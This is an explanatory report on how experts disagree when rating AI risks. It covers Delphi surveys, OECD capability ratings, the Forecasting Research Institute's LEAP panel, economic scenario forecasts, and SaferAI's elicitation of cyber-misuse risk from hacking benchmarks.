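The study distinguishes between *empirical* disagreement, which better evidence could settle, and *normative* disagreement, which depends on values. It describes disagreement about vulnerability as largely empirical, because who is exposed to a risk is a question of fact. It describes disagreement about responsibility as largely normative. For example, people who know exactly how a harmful AI system came about may still disagree about how much to blame the company that rented out the computers.

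The comments include clear examples of normative disagreement. One expert thought that holding AI developers more responsible than users for biased decisions was like holding a knife maker responsible for stabbings. Another rated governments and regulators only "minimally responsible" for AI fraud, arguing that judges are not responsible for crimes. More data about fraud would probably not change this expert's mind. Most of the panel rated governments and regulators highly responsible for nearly all the risks.

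But the difference between vulnerability and responsibility doesn't exactly match the difference between facts and values, because the survey's definition of responsibility included both. It covered whether an actor ought to address a risk, whether it has the skills and resources to do so, and whether it helps to cause the harm. The last two are at least partly factual. Experts gave one rating for all three, so the study can't show which of them they disagreed about.

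Some disagreement about vulnerability was about the meaning of the word. One expert objected to the panel's view that users were highly vulnerable to attacks on AI systems, writing that users would suffer the consequences but that the exposed parties were developers and the companies deploying the systems. Another thought regulators could not be vulnerable to a failure of regulation, because failing at one's job is not the same as being harmed. The organisers could resolve disagreements like these by defining the question better, without new evidence or a change in values.

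Whether someone calls a new AI development "significant" or "routine" depends on their view of the facts, their values and what they mean by "significant". When two people choose different labels, the labels alone don't show which of these they disagree about, or whether more evidence would help.

Evidence could in principle settle disagreement about the probability of catastrophe, but that evidence may not exist until a catastrophe happens or fails to happen. The team suggests that adversarial collaboration might resolve disagreements that its survey did not, but the 2023 debate used that approach and hardly reduced the disagreement.

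### Did the experts change one another's minds?

The published results do not show whether the experts' ratings converged. Neither the paper nor its supplement gives the spread of ratings for each round, and the charts in MIT's *Delphi findings* do not compare rounds. The supplement quotes some experts who revised their ratings and others who refused to.

Some experts gave reasons for changing their ratings that suggest they were really persuaded. One changed the rating for schools and universities from "minimally vulnerable" to "highly vulnerable" to the risks of many AI agents interacting after reading other people's comments. The expert noted that schools hold sensitive records and vary widely in ability to respond to technical failures. Another raised the severity rating for competition between AI developers after considering how many disasters might begin with companies cutting corners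 on safety.

Other experts kept their ratings. One, who thought every actor was at least highly vulnerable to false information, wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating." Feedback can also widen disagreement. Another expert raised several ratings for overreliance on AI because the other experts' ratings seemed too low.

These comments show that some people were persuaded and others resisted, but not how common either was. The team chose three to five excerpts for each risk, partly for their clarity and distinct reasoning. People who changed a rating merely to match everyone else are also unlikely to have said so in a comment.

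Even a fall in spread between the first and last rounds would be hard to interpret, because people left the study. Suppose 100 experts rate an item and 85 are within one point of the median, short of the 90% needed for consensus. If 13 of those 85 and 8 of the 15 dissenters then drop out, 72 of the remaining 79 (91%) are within one point. The item now reaches consensus although nobody has changed a rating. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare the first and final ratings of the people who stayed.

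Pre-filled answers would have the opposite effect. In later rounds, the form already contained each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but also made it easy to leave a rating alone. An unchanged rating may reflect a firm opinion or a skipped question, so it is weak evidence that the expert would give the same answer on a blank form. The experts may also have had little chance to revise their severity ratings. The supplement's example of feedback on vulnerability is from the second and third rounds, but its example for severity is from the third round only.

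Separating persuasion from conformity would take an experiment. Before asking experts to rate again, the organisers could show one group only the charts of other people's ratings, show a second only the written reasons, and give a third no feedback. If ratings changed as much in the first group as in the second, conformity would be the more likely explanation. Some experts might reasonably defer to colleagues who know more, but the survey did not identify them. The third group would show how much ratings change without feedback, since an unusually high or low first answer is often followed by a more typical one.

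### The OECD's ratings of AI capabilities

The OECD had already met some of these problems with much more specific questions. For its AI and the Future of Skills project, it asked computer scientists whether AI could answer questions from tests designed for people. The experts rated the literacy and numeracy questions in the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills in 2016, and again in 2021 and 2022. Other exercises in 2022 covered school science questions and occupational tasks. The ratings of AI from those years are now mainly of historical interest, but they are still useful evidence about how experts rate a shared list of items.

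The first panel met for two days and answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" to each of 113 questions. Most of the later exercises used a modified Delphi method, in which experts completed a survey, discussed the results in a three-hour online meeting, and could then revise their ratings.

Baret and colleagues report that experts often explained in the meetings how they would now change their answers, but none went back to change them in the survey, which had taken a long time to complete the first time. The final ratings were therefore out of date, and the organisers had to rely on the discussion as well. The same could have happened in the 272-person study, where leaving an answer unchanged was even easier.

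Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was generally low in these exercises. The ratings varied considerably, so the low values are probably not just the result of one answer dominating, which can lower kappa even when raters mostly agree. Between 2016 and the later exercises, agreement increased on the literacy questions but not on the numeracy questions.

The wording of the 2021 survey strongly affected its numeracy ratings. The experts' scores differed, but their written reasons and discussion showed that they largely agreed about what AI could do. Some rated whether a system could answer the particular questions they were shown, while others treated those questions as a sample of a broader ability, which is much harder to achieve. The instructions also asked them to imagine a team with a year and $1 million to build the system, and some thought that budget unrealistic.

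A similar ambiguity arises whenever a model scores high on a new test, because one person may judge the score itself and another the ability it seems to imply.

For later exercises, the organisers described each test in more detail, gave sample questions, and told experts to imagine one system that could handle all the tests. They also asked how confident experts were that their imagined system could do the task, so that one scale would capture both the AI's ability and the expert's certainty. A middling answer could therefore mean either that the system would probably struggle or that the expert did not know. The experts understood the task better after these changes, but they still did not reach an overall consensus in their ratings.

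Experts also disagreed because they had different specialisms. An expert in language processing might not know how well AI could interpret images, and so underrate it on a question with a diagram. In the meetings, experts could tell one another about results the others had missed. Baret and colleagues conclude that the experts reached a broad consensus in most cases once the organisers took their explanations into account. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between independent ratings, because the experts were no longer anonymous in the meetings and the organisers had to judge for themselves whether the group agreed.

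The OECD also tested whether a panel larger than its usual 10 to 15 experts would help. For the science questions, it approached 170 experienced computer scientists and also recruited graduate students. Only 18 of the experienced scientists completed the survey, along with 15 students. Payment made the most difference to completion. More than half of the experienced scientists offered €800 finished, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered co-authorship of a report, although each group had only 11 people.

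Baret and colleagues found that small and large panels gave similar combined results. This supports using a small panel to estimate an average, though nearly half of the extra raters in this test were students. The members of each panel may still have disagreed, because individual differences can cancel out in an average.

The OECD eventually shifted its focus from expert ratings to direct measures of AI performance, such as benchmarks and competitions. Experts had kept citing these measures to justify their ratings, so it made sense to use them directly. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023) sets out a plan for indicators that combine direct measures with expert input. Direct tests can replace much of the guesswork about what an AI system can do, but experts still have to judge what a score means for risk.

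## Forecasting panels and surveys of AI specialists and policy staff

The 272-person Delphi study reports average ratings for each AI risk but little about how widely individual answers varied. The Forecasting Research Institute measures such variation directly in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it launched in June 2025. It plans to survey the same people about once a month for at least three years, repeating some questions to see who has changed their mind. Most questions are about what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and what effects it will have. The answers therefore show whether experts make similar forecasts, but not whether they would judge a new result the same way.

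### Who is on the panel

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, tried to recruit the experts policymakers would most likely consult. By the third survey, 339 had taken part: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The team found computer scientists mainly through citation counts and top-rated conference papers, and industry staff through their work on leading models or for well-funded companies. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public.

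Most of the 119 policy specialists worked for think tanks and research institutes such as Brookings, RAND and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, and the list of their most common employers includes no government departments. Results for this group may not apply to civil servants, who have less time to study AI and have to defend their decisions to ministers.

Each wave has five or six questions and takes the median expert 44 minutes. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued reasons. Even so, only about 7% of the 4,013 people on the team's candidate lists completed a survey. The share was about 11% for policy specialists and 3% for industry staff.

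People with ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members work on AI risk, made up 14% of invitees but 28% of respondents. Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of invitees and 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for such differences, and the averages hardly changed. Reweighting cannot correct for characteristics that nobody recorded, such as how worried people were before they were invited.

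### Uncertainty and disagreement

For most numerical questions, each expert gives a median forecast and a range that they think has an even chance of containing the answer. Murphy and colleagues fit a probability distribution to each expert's answers, pool the distributions, and divide the variance of the result into two parts:

total variance = average variance of each expert's own forecast + variance between the experts' mean forecasts

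Suppose two experts forecast the share of US work hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030. One expects 10% and the other 20%, and each forecast has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the experts' own uncertainty contributes 25. Their forecasts average 15%, and each is 5 points away from that average, so disagreement also contributes 25. The total variance is 50, half from each source.

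Across all the questions that allowed experts to express uncertainty, each expert's own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance in the panel's answers and disagreement between experts for 51%. On work hours in 2030, the median expert forecast 18%, but a quarter of the experts forecast 9% or less and a quarter 30% or more.

The 51% is a relative figure, so it can rise even if the experts move no further apart. If the two experts in the example still expected 10% and 20% but became more confident, each with a standard deviation of 1 point, disagreement would account for 96% of the variance.

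The panel forecast what share of US ride-hailing trips self-driving cars would provide in 2030. The middle half of the public's median forecasts ran from 5% to 29%, a narrower band than the experts' 10% to 40%. Disagreement still accounted for more of the variance among the public (66%) than among experts (47%), because members of the public typically gave tighter ranges around their own forecasts.

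Some of what the method counts as disagreement may also be occasion noise, because each expert answers a question only once in a wave.

### How historic a technology will AI be?

In one LEAP question, panellists judge the significance of AI as a whole on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact on society. The scale is roughly logarithmic, like the earthquake scale. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is at level 8 ("technology of the century"), and the rise of humans is at level 10. Panellists divide 100% across levels 5 to 10 according to how likely they think AI is to be at each level in 2040.

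They first answered in the summer of 2025 and again in Wave 8, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the new results, and the table compares the average probabilities.

| AI's impact by 2040 | Experts, 2025 | Experts, 2026 | Superforecasters, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology of the decade or less | 37% | 30% | 34.5% |
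| Technology of the century | 31% | 35% | 34% |
| Technology of the millennium or more | 32% | 35% | 31.5% |

Among people who answered both times, the mean level rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

Individuals moved more than these averages suggest. Fifteen per cent of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by as much, so many of the larger changes cancelled out. Some participants may have drawn opposite conclusions from the same nine months of AI news, and others may have used the scale differently the second time, but the averages do not distinguish between these explanations.

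The experts did converge on a most likely level. The share who gave "technology of the century" the highest probability rose from 38% to 53%. The chance that two of these experts picked at random in 2026 favoured the same one of the six levels was between a third and a half, depending on how the other 47% were split.

That is modest agreement on a question with broad categories. The question also measures the size of AI's impact, not its danger. In the same wave, 57.5% of experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive, so people who expect the same size of impact may still disagree about whether to welcome it.

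### Do policy staff and technical experts expect different things?

Murphy and colleagues found no systematic difference between the forecasts of policy specialists and computer scientists. They compared every pair of the four expert groups on 68 forecasts about the speed and impact of AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, only 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference at the 5% level.

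Chance alone would produce about 20 significant results. The 32 found would be a noticeable excess if the comparisons were independent, but the comparisons come from only 14 questions, each with several dates or percentiles, so one difference can be counted many times. Murphy and colleagues reasonably treat the result as close to chance.

The comparison could still have missed moderate differences. With 76 computer scientists and 119 policy specialists, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations, which would be 6 percentage points if individual forecasts had a standard deviation of 15 points. The test would usually miss a gap half that size, and each wave had fewer respondents than these totals. The team also used unweighted answers for these tests, so people with ties to effective altruism were overrepresented. If those people hold similar views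 whatever their job, they may have made the groups look more alike.

Policy staff and technical experts give similar forecasts on average, but each group contains both sceptics and enthusiasts. One expert called a scenario of rapid AI progress "unhinged", while another thought there was wide consensus that AI was evolving rapidly. A policy specialist and a computer scientist picked at random will probably disagree about as much as two computer scientists. Replacing advisers from one profession with advisers from the other would be unlikely to change an organisation's average forecast much, but any single adviser's forecast could be far from that average.

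The 2025 survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* linked knowledge of AI safety to worry about catastrophe. This knowledge may divide experts more than their profession does. LEAP groups computer scientists together whether they study AI safety or have never read about it, so comparing professions would miss this division.

Experts and superforecasters differed somewhat more than the four professions did. In the first three waves, their answers did not differ significantly on 69% of the forecasts, and where they did, the superforecasters usually expected less progress. By Wave 8, superforecasters expected faster progress on at least one important measure. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the median expert expected it by 2030.

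### The Millennium Prize question as a check

In 2025 the panel also forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. These are seven mathematics problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000, and only one had been solved at the time of the survey. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The middle half of the answers ran from 10% to 50% for 2030 and from 30% to 81% for 2040.

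AI solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems in the autumn of 2026. In September, OpenAI announced that its internal model had settled the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes this as only the second of the problems ever solved. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, quotes him as saying he discovered the proof "working with Claude".

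The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separate programs had checked the logic.

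Both results came more than four years before the end of 2030. An expert who had forecast a 50% chance by that date gave the outcome five times the probability of one who had forecast 10%. Their Brier scores (the squared error, so lower is better) would be 0.25 and 0.81. This is good evidence that the more optimistic quarter of the panel understood AI's progress in mathematics better, but it covers only one subject. The outcome also doesn't prove a 10% forecast wrong, since one in ten events given that probability should happen.

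In their written reasons, experts who gave high probabilities most often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were within a year or a year and a half of solving one of the problems. The problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes, and a rival company announced the result a few months later than he had estimated. Experts who gave low probabilities generally did not mention his claim or dismissed it as corporate publicity. One cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. Both groups could have read both statements, so they disagreed partly about whom to believe.

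Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, asks whether the Riemann result is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". An expert's answer depends on how closely they connect mathematical ability with danger. The panel was asked to forecast the proof but not about this connection, so its forecasts don't show what the experts think the proof means for risk.

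### Disagreement about the effects of capable AI

In Wave 9, in May and June 2026, the panel estimated the risk of an AI-related catastrophe under slow and rapid AI progress to 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave a 2% chance that such a catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of the world's population by 2100 if progress was slow, and a 10% chance if it was rapid. For the period to 2030, the figures were 0.08% and 1%. In their written reasons, forecasters on both sides agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt.

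In the same wave, they agreed less about when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds. Anthropic had by then chosen to withhold its Mythos model. Forecasters who expected an early restriction thought this showed that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected a late one argued that governments have less need to act if companies hold models back voluntarily.

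In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much disagreement arises in this way. They surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Respondents forecast outcomes such as US economic growth, gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and then forecast the same outcomes again under each scenario. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks.

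A consistent forecaster's overall growth forecast is the average of their forecasts for the three scenarios, weighted by how likely they think each scenario is. Two people can therefore disagree about growth because they give the scenarios different probabilities, or because they expect different growth in the same scenario.

For example, suppose four economists all expect 2% growth without rapid AI progress. The first two expect 4% growth with rapid progress, but one gives it a 10% chance and the other 30%, so their overall forecasts are 2.2% and 2.6%. The other two both give rapid progress a 20% chance, but one expects it to bring 3% growth and the other 8%, so their overall forecasts are 2.2% and 3.2%. The second pair agree on how likely rapid progress is, but their forecasts are more than twice as far apart as the first pair's.

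Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came more from differing views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy than of how quickly it would arrive. They contrast this with Cunningham's argument that the pace of progress is the main source of disagreement. Economists' overall forecasts were fairly close together, but the range widened when they assumed rapid progress. As in LEAP, differences between groups, including policy researchers, were small compared with differences within them.

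If the same is true of catastrophic risk, better tests of what AI can do would settle only the smaller part of the disagreement. The 2023 debate between sceptics and worried experts fits this pattern, since both sides expected powerful AI this century but disagreed about whether it would be dangerous.

However, the study's method probably exaggerates how much of the disagreement is about AI's economic effects. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, while the long-run forecasts are for 2050. Two economists who imagine the same AI in 2030 may expect very different systems 20 years later, and the method would count this as disagreement about economic effects. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so respondents could imagine AI that barely matched the description or far exceeded it, and their forecasts would differ accordingly.

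Foreign policy experts disagree about how AI will develop as well as about its effects. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, report a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, about the world in 2035. The experts were almost evenly divided about who would be able to build the most advanced AI, with 46% expecting only a few actors to have that ability and 54% expecting it to spread to dozens of states and other groups.

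Brandt and Segal suggest that one camp expects better AI to keep requiring more data and computing power, which few can afford, while the other expects breakthroughs that make it cheaper. This explanation is plausible, though the percentages alone cannot confirm it. If it is right, a small laboratory matching the best models at low cost would be important news to the first camp but roughly what the second expected.

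The same experts agreed much more about governance. Only 5% expected domestic regulators and courts to keep pace with AI, and more than 80% expected international rules to be fragmented. More than 70% thought a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change. They may therefore agree that an accident would matter politically, even if they disagree about what it would reveal about the technology. The survey had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether foreign policy specialists see AI differently from technical experts.

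### How the wording of a question changes the answer

A dispute over LEAP in November 2025 showed how easily organisers can misreport what experts believe. The panel had read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. The first version of the report stated that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was.

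Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, pointed out that a predicted vote share is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

The share of the panel an expert expects to choose "rapid" can be much higher than the probability the expert gives to rapid progress. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% if it doesn't. The expected share choosing "rapid" is then 0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 15%, or 22.5%. An answer close to the published 23% could therefore come from someone who gives rapid progress less than half that probability.

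Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, at first defended presenting the answers as probabilities. No official statistic will establish which scenario came true, and asking people to predict the panel's later verdict gives the team answers it can score and reward. This justifies asking the question, but not reporting the answers as probabilities. By early December the institute had corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

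Later surveys avoided this problem. Karger and colleagues asked directly for the probability of each scenario. In Wave 8, the institute asked for the probability that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The answer is a real probability, but it depends partly on how much the forecaster trusts the panel to recognise such a system.

Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario was too ambitious to be the lowest option. It included AI that could do half of all freelance software jobs lasting about eight hours, and robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard thought this was close to artificial general intelligence, and worried that making it the slowest option would push answers upwards. Murphy replied that "best matching" also covered slower progress, and that some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.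 Adding a slower option would have addressed Bouchard's concern about the scale, but would not have resolved the disagreement about what AI could already do.

Bouchard cited two other surveys in which the form of the question seemed to change the answers greatly. In a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do all human tasks by 2047, but the equivalent date for all human occupations was 2116. The two questions also differed in other ways, as only the one about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the one about occupations came after questions about specific jobs.

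In the other survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked respondents for the probability of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when respondents gave a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when they gave odds of "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events, such as a lightning strike. The first figure is 750,000 times the second. By comparison, the median AI expert and the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament differed by a factor of about eight on AI-caused extinction. Murphy considered this mainly a problem of measuring very small probabilities, and said that LEAP would include its own tests of how question format affects answers.

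## Expert estimates of what a benchmark result means for cyber risk

Forecasting panels mostly ask what AI will be able to do. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, instead showed cybersecurity experts hacking exercises and asked how much an AI model that could solve each one would help criminals. This is close to judging a new AI result, except that the model is imaginary and the experts answer in numbers. They mostly agreed that harder exercises implied more danger, but their estimates for the same exercise sometimes differed by a factor of two.

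### The IDEA protocol

SaferAI used the IDEA protocol, a modified Delphi method whose name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the steps:

1. Each expert studies the material and makes a first estimate alone.
2. The experts see one another's estimates and reasons, and discuss them with a facilitator.
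3. Each expert makes a second estimate, which may be the same as the first.
4. The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and let experts share evidence. They don't have to agree, so the spread of their second estimates still shows how far they differ, although those estimates are no longer independent.

Under the full protocol, experts give four numbers for each item: the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. For example, an expert might put an attack's chance of success between 50% and 80%, with a best guess of 70%, and be 80% confident in that range. Letting experts choose their own confidence level is supposed to reduce overconfidence, but it makes their ranges harder to compare. If beliefs follow a bell curve, an expert who is 50% confident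 in a range is about 2.4 times as uncertain as one who is 90% confident in the same range.

### The Cybench pilot

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports a small initial pilot that used Cybench, a set of 40 exercises in which the solver must break into a prepared program or system to find a hidden piece of text. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took on each exercise, which gives a rough measure of its difficulty.

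The experts considered a criminal group attacking a large US company. Forecasters in another study had given the group a 25% chance of making and deploying working malware without AI. For each of five exercises, the experts estimated what that chance would be if the group had full access to a model that could solve that exercise but none harder. They had seven and a half minutes to read and make a first estimate, five minutes to discuss it and two and a half to revise it.

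The team invited 20 people from think tanks, universities, research laboratories and governments. Nine attended the two-hour online workshop, and two of them left after an hour. The team then excluded the answers of two others who had misunderstood the question. Of the seven people whose answers remained, only five had rated every exercise. The team had split the participants into two groups to keep colleagues from the same organisation apart.

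| Exercise (fastest human time) | Group A, first | Group A, final | Group B, first | Group B, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun (7 minutes) | 27–35% | 28–29% | 25–75% | 25.5–30% |
| Network Tools (42 minutes) | 35–55% | 35–45% | 25.1–30% | 27–28% |
| Unbreakable (2 hours) | 30–50% | 32–45% | 30% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail (4 hours) | 40–60% | 55–60% | 32–35% | 33% |
| Frog WAF (5.5 hours) | 65–75% | 70–75% | 37–38% | 38% |

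The largest revision was on the easiest exercise, where one expert lowered an estimate from 75% to 30%, probably because the discussion cleared up a misunderstanding. In Group A, the average distance between the highest and lowest estimates fell from about 16 percentage points to 7. But the gap between the groups' averages grew on the hard exercises, from 18 to 25 points on Just Another Pickle Jail and from about 33 to 34 on Frog WAF.

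Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that solved such hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought the exercises were too self-contained, because real malware has to deal with many connected problems at once. They also thought that few criminals know how to use a model well.

The discussions may have helped to create this split. While rating the last exercise, one member of Group B mentioned a suggestion from the discussion to think more about whether an exercise resembled a real network and less about how hard it was. So the "first" estimates for later exercises already reflected earlier discussions. Chance is also a plausible explanation for the split. If the five people who rated everything had fixed views and the team had split them at random into groups of three and two, the two most sceptical would have formed the group of two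 one time in ten.

All five gave the easiest exercise their lowest estimate and the hardest their highest, so they disagreed mainly about how much the danger grew. The format may partly explain this agreement, because the exercises came in order of difficulty and some participants felt inclined to raise their estimate each time.

Suppose each expert had called a result significant if it raised the criminals' chance of success by at least 10 percentage points. Based on their final estimates, they would all have agreed that the result on the hardest exercise was significant and that the result on the easiest was not, but they would have disagreed about all three in between. With a threshold of 15 points, they would have disagreed about the hardest as well.

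### From a benchmark score to an amount of damage

To turn an estimate like this into a risk, Murray and colleagues place it in a chain of six terms:

expected yearly damage = criminal groups × attempts per group × P(gaining entry) × P(malware works) × P(reaching the goal) × damage per successful attack

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. The pilot estimated only the malware term, so the other numbers in this example are invented. The example assumes that 10 groups each make 5 attempts a year, 30% of attempts gain entry, 40% of those that also have working malware reach their goal, and each success causes $10 million in damage. With the baseline malware probability of 25%, the expected damage is $15 million a year.

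Now suppose a new model reliably solves every Cybench exercise up to the difficulty of Frog WAF. Group A's average final estimate for the malware step was about 72%, which raises the estimated damage by about $28 million, to $43 million. Group B's was 38%, which raises it by only $8 million, to about $23 million.

The example leaves out any effect of AI on the other five terms, such as more attempts or larger thefts. It also assumes that the criminals can get past the model's safeguards, as the experts in the pilot were told to assume.

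For the models available at the time, including OpenAI's o1, the pilot's estimate of the chance of success was 30% to 35%. That figure is now out of date, but experts would have the same disagreement about any new score.

### Why estimates of quantities differed more

In December 2025, SaferAI published *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a larger study that covered nearly all the terms in such a chain. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts considered a gang of about ten people with roughly $1 million who break into small and medium-sized companies, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom. The exercises came from Cybench and from BountyBench, which uses real software flaws that companies have paid people to find.

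Each of the ten terms had five exercises, so every expert had to make 50 sets of estimates and could then revise them all. They worked in their own time over several weeks. Between the two rounds, superforecasters led an online discussion.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities (such as the number of attackers, attempts per attacker and damage per attack) than about probabilities. They also disagreed more about quantities, but not about probabilities, as the exercises became harder.

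Murray and colleagues note that this may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%. The gang already had a 70% chance of gaining higher privileges on a victim's network without AI, so AI could multiply that chance by at most 1.43. The number of attackers has no similar limit. This difference in scale still affects the result, because the terms are multiplied together. Two experts who put the chance of gaining higher privileges at 90% and 99% differ by only a tenth in expected damage, while two who expect 300 and 900 attackers differ by a factor of three. If one expert's numbers for attackers, attempts and damage per attack are each twice another's, their totals differ by a factor of eight.

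Experts with the same best guess can also disagree about the average. For quantities, the study fits a distribution with this mean:

mean = (lower limit + 4 × most likely value + upper limit) / 6

Suppose two experts both give 400 as the most likely number of attackers and 200 as the lower limit. If the fitted upper limit is 1,000 for one and 3,000 for the other, their means are 467 and 800. Comparing only their best guesses would not show this disagreement.

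Discussion brought the nine experts only somewhat closer to agreement. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) later analysed their answers in *Scalable Delphi* and found that a measure of the panel's spread fell from 0.73 in the first round to 0.55 in the second.

Two experts gave odd answers. One gave a number only a third as large as the baseline, which would mean that AI made the criminals much less effective. Murray and colleagues suspect that this expert had ignored the baseline. The other gave the same answer for every exercise linked to one of the terms, however easy or hard. This expert may have been careless or may have held a considered view. Several experts argued that company policy decides whether a victim pays a ransom, and someone who believes that has little reason to change the estimate when a model gets better at hacking. It's impossible to tell from the numbers alone which explanation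 is right, so it helps that the protocol also collects reasons.

### Were the outliers less confident?

An expert who disagrees with eight equally well-informed colleagues has a reason to be less sure. Murray and colleagues used a measure they call *coherence to consensus* to test whether the experts were less sure when they disagreed with the group. For each answer, they calculated the width of the expert's range (the highest plausible value minus the lowest) and the distance between the expert's best guess and the group's average. For each expert, they calculated the Spearman rank correlation between width and distance across that expert's answers.

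A correlation near 1 means an expert gave the widest ranges on the questions where their estimates were furthest from the group's. The nine experts' correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts adjusted their confidence according to how far they were from the group, and others hardly did.

The measure compares each expert's answers with that expert's other answers, so an expert who was far from the group and gave very wide ranges on every question could still score zero. The measure also ignores the confidence level, the fourth number in the protocol, so it treats a range held with 50% confidence the same as one held with 90%. If the calculation mixes dollars and percentages without rescaling them, the dollar questions will tend to have both the widest ranges and the largest distances from the average, which raises the correlation regardless of the expert's attitude.

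A low score is not necessarily a fault, because an expert who knows something the others don't should confidently give a different estimate. The study can't identify such an expert because it has no true values to check the estimates against.

### What the test measures and how attackers behave

Two experts can see the same benchmark result and expect different amounts of harm because they disagree about what the test measures or about what criminals would do with the ability. The discussions in the ransomware study include clear cases of both.

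Experts were unsure whether a model that was strong at coding would also be better at persuading victims to pay a ransom. Some argued that the two abilities used to improve together, but that newer training methods had weakened the link. On breaking into systems, some thought that one exercise resembled attacks on real websites more closely than the harder exercises did, so solving it might matter more.

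When experts estimated the number of attackers, they mainly considered criminals. Many ransomware gangs rent their tools from larger groups, and one such group, LockBit, had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Some experts concluded that the need for trust and money keeps newcomers out, and that AI doesn't change that need. Others expected newcomers to work alone, using old, publicly available ransomware code. Experts also disagreed about whether gangs that could attack more often would want to, since more attacks draw more police attention.

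Some disagreements were about how well victims are defended. Sceptics said an attacker's success in gaining higher privileges depends mostly on how well the company has set up its defences, while others replied that most small companies have set them up badly.

Better tests could settle the question about negotiation, but they would show little about whether gangs want to attack more often. Researchers need evidence about criminals for that, such as police records or leaked messages. The larger spread in estimates of attackers and attempts suggests that criminals' behaviour is an important source of disagreement, but each of those estimates also depends on what the expert thinks the exercise shows. A study could separate these two sources of disagreement by telling every expert to assume that gangs using the model had succeeded twice as often in a realistic trial, and then asking how many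 gangs would attack. Any remaining disagreement would mostly be about behaviour.

The raw score also needs interpretation. OpenAI's o3 model, running in a coding tool, found five of the BountyBench flaws, which ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in the study's ordering of 47 tasks by difficulty. The experts' estimates assume that a model can solve every task up to some level of difficulty and few beyond it, so the team had to pick a level. It added the five ranks to get 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so it treated the model as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. Another team could reasonably have chosen a much higher or lower level.

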